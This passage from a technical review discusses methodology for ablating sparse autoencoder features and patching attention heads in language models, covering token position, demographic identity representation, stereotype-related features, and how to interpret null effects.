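v_feature / (v_feature + v_interaction + v_residual/n)

Here each v is a part of the variance and n is the number of SAEs. Moving from own peaks to shared tokens raised this value from 0.738 to 0.869 in Gemma 2 and from 0.634 to 0.767 in Gemma 3. The interaction is in the denominator, so most of this rise reflects the previous result.

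Differences between tokens were the largest source of variation overall. An earlier measurement used 96 sequences and covered 200 features per SAE, each at six of its own peaks. Differences between those tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and differences between features for 16.9%. Position in the text, activation size and activation rank together explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens, so a researcher can't correct for the choice of token with a simple adjustment.

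#### What this means for published scores

A published ablation score describes a feature at a particular token or set of tokens. Scores for similar features in two SAEs may differ because the tests used different tokens, even if both measurements are accurate. In an earlier version of his paper, Noël concluded that causal importance isn't a property of a feature at all, but he withdrew that conclusion because of the shared-token results.

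The study also checked how five papers, including those by Templeton and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, reported their ablations. According to its text, none reported the position, but its table lists Templeton and colleagues as using one selected token. The check covers only what the papers reported, so it can't show that their researchers made mistakes.

Noël recommends reporting which positions each test used and how many, dividing effects by the size of the ablation, excluding special tokens, and giving the range of results across SAEs. Both models in the study are from the Gemma family, and the shared rule kept only 55% of the evaluated features in one model and 35% in the other. Agreement about position was lower for the features it left out, so the problem may be larger for them.

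Exemplar prompts make this advice easier to follow because the researcher labels the name and the full stop before looking at any activations. They can then test two SAEs at exactly the same tokens. If a feature doesn't fire at one of these tokens, the researcher should treat that as a result rather than move the test to the token where the feature fires most strongly.

### Reading an identity at the final token

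An identity can be easy to read at the final token and still have little effect on the answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied this in Mistral 7B with demographic groups such as Democrats aged 30–49. It used the outputs of attention heads instead of SAE features, but the same question about position applies.

For each pair of groups, Robbani compared the distance between their answers to questions from Pew, a US survey organization, with the distance between a head's outputs at the final token of a prompt describing each group. A high rank correlation between the two sets of distances meant that pairs of groups with more different answers also tended to have more different head outputs.

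The study described each group with four templates:

| Template | Wording | Text between the last value and the final full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Third person | "This survey respondent's ATTRIBUTE is VALUE and their ATTRIBUTE is VALUE." | None |
| First person | "I am answering this survey. My ATTRIBUTE is VALUE and my ATTRIBUTE is VALUE." | None |
| Profile | A list of both attributes, then "This respondent is about to answer opinion questions." | One sentence |
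| Question and answer | A question about both attributes, then "Answer: Their ATTRIBUTE is VALUE and their ATTRIBUTE is VALUE." | None |

In three templates, the identity ends right before the final token, so these templates can't show how far the information travels. The paper's main text describes the fourth template as ending with "Answer:", but the full wording in its appendix continues with the two attributes. That difference would change both the final token and the information available to the model there.

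The templates agreed fairly well for some attributes but not for others. The standard deviation of the correlation across templates was 0.02–0.05 for age with party and for education with income, but 0.12–0.13 when race was one of the attributes. At the best head for race and religion, the correlation was 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another, so a researcher using only one template could have reported either a weak or a moderately strong representation.

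#### Whether the answer depends on it

To test whether the model used this information, Robbani first replaced the whole identity in the prompt. This moved the predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their total error. Because this effect was so small, no intervention on one part of the model could be expected to have a large one.

Patching one to three heads at the final token, where the model made its prediction, had no detectable effect. A stronger patch replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the identity token. For age and party, this moved predictions towards the other group's real answers by 41% as much as replacing the full identity, but the result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two experiments patched different numbers of heads, so they don't show that the identity token matters more than the final token.

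Head 16 in layer 11 had significant correlations for all six combinations of attributes, but patching it alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction. For race and religion, patching it moved predictions slightly away from the other group's real answers on average, and did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs tested. Robbani also shuffled the numbers in the patched vector, which kept its length but destroyed its structure. The shuffled patch changed the output about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

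Robbani then patched all the heads in each layer, one layer at a time. The only result that remained statistically significant after correction was at layer 11 for race and political ideology, where patching had 42% of the effect of replacing the identity. This combination had one of the lower correlations with survey answers, about 0.30, while age and party had the highest, about 0.63. Six combinations are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that patching doesn't always have the clearest effect where the representation is clearest.

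The original correlations also came from prompts without an opinion question. When the model was about to answer such a question, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Representation was still unrelated to effect in the comparison with the patching results. For a beekeeper feature, it is safest to record the trace on the same prompt used for ablation, particularly when the question adds a new final token.

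### Choosing features by words, correlations or effects

An intervention can test only the features a researcher has selected, so the selection method affects what it finds. One method is to select features whose directions point towards particular words in the model's output vocabulary. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) call the closest word a feature's lexical anchor. The feature might make its anchor more likely in the output, but it need not fire on that word.

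The researchers selected features by comparing answers that fit a stereotype with answers that didn't. In one example, the question was whether a grandfather or a grandson had trouble using a phone. They recorded the features at the answer token and kept those that best separated the two answers. A feature counted as anchored if its cosine similarity with a vocabulary item exceeded 99% of the values for random directions.

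They then ablated features one at a time and measured the change in stereotyping on a separate test. A negative change means less measured bias:

| SAE collection | Anchored features | Average change in bias | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 46.9% | −0.055 | 50 |
| Gemma-Scope | 41.7% | −0.016 | About 158 |
| Llama-Multi | 8.8% | +0.0002 | About 10,827 |
| Qwen-Multi | 0.8% | −0.0008 | About 26,893 |

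The two collections with more anchored features had larger average effects, but they were also far sparser. Qwen-Multi activates about 82% of its 32,768 features on each token, so removing one would probably change little, whatever its direction. The comparison between collections is therefore weak evidence about lexical anchoring.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that a feature's similarity to its anchor barely predicted the effect of ablating it in Llama-Scope, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.036 in two groups of features. A beekeeper feature whose closest output word is "bees" would therefore still need an ablation test. Removing features associated with disability increased measured bias by 0.280 on average in Llama-Scope but reduced it by 0.090 in Gemma-Scope. The researchers didn't limit ablation to particular tokens, so their results can't show where in the text the features had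 their effects.

#### Attribution and correlation

Another choice is between features that accompany a concept and features that affect the answer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared the two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their prompts asked the model to match names or professions with a race, gender or level of education. They selected the top 100 features per layer in two main ways:

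- **Correlation** measures how closely a feature's activation follows the presence of a demographic label.
- **Attribution** estimates how much the log-probability of the answer would fall if the feature's activation were zero.

Attribution uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in activation. Shan and Mueller averaged the gradients over several steps between zero and the feature's real activation, then multiplied by that activation. This takes much less compute than ablating every feature separately.

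Neither attribution nor correlation was best for every task. Removing attribution features found with names reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1% and race bias by 34.2%. The model's accuracy at recognizing gender from names rose by 0.8%, and its accuracy for race fell by 2.1%. Removing correlation features found with the task about race and professions lowered name accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced bias.

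For education, the results were reversed. Removing attribution features increased bias by 75.5%, because the model assigned a bachelor's degree to too many professions. Removing correlation features reduced bias by 30.7%. The bias score for education compared the model's answers with US labor statistics, while the scores for race and gender used equal shares for each group, so the size of these changes isn't directly comparable between tasks.

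The researchers read and ablated features only at the last token before the dash that separated each pair. When the name came first, that token was both the end of the name and the position from which the model predicted the label. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the name from that of the final position, as with exemplar prompts that end in "beekeeper".

Attribution can estimate the effect of each token separately in the same calculation, so a researcher could use it to choose positions for full ablation. But if the name and the full stop can compensate for each other, changing either one alone has little effect, and attribution can underestimate both. The most promising positions therefore need testing together as well as separately.

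### What a null effect shows

If ablating a beekeeper feature on "keeper" doesn't change the answer, the feature may be unnecessary at that token, but there are several other possibilities:

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The feature was barely active there | Look at its activation on that token |
| The model had already copied the information | Ablate at a lower layer, or on the name and later tokens together |
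| Other features carried the same information | Ablate the related features together |
| Later layers compensated | Compare the outputs of later heads with and without the ablation |
| The answer hardly depended on the beekeeper | Replace "beekeeper" with "shepherd" in the prompt |
| The effect appeared elsewhere in the text | Measure predictions at other positions |
| There were too few prompts | Calculate a confidence interval for the effect |

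The effect of replacing the name gives a scale for judging the effect of ablating the feature. Suppose that changing "beekeeper" to "shepherd" lowers the logit difference between "bees" and "sheep" by 5.0, while ablating the feature on the name lowers it by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.20. Based on the upper end of that interval, removing this feature at this layer and position probably has at most about 4% of the effect of changing the name. This is evidence against a large individual contribution, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for the feature in combination with others.

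If changing the beekeeper's name lowers the logit difference by only 0.20, the same interval is almost useless. Its upper end is as large as that whole drop, so the feature could account for all of the drop or none of it.
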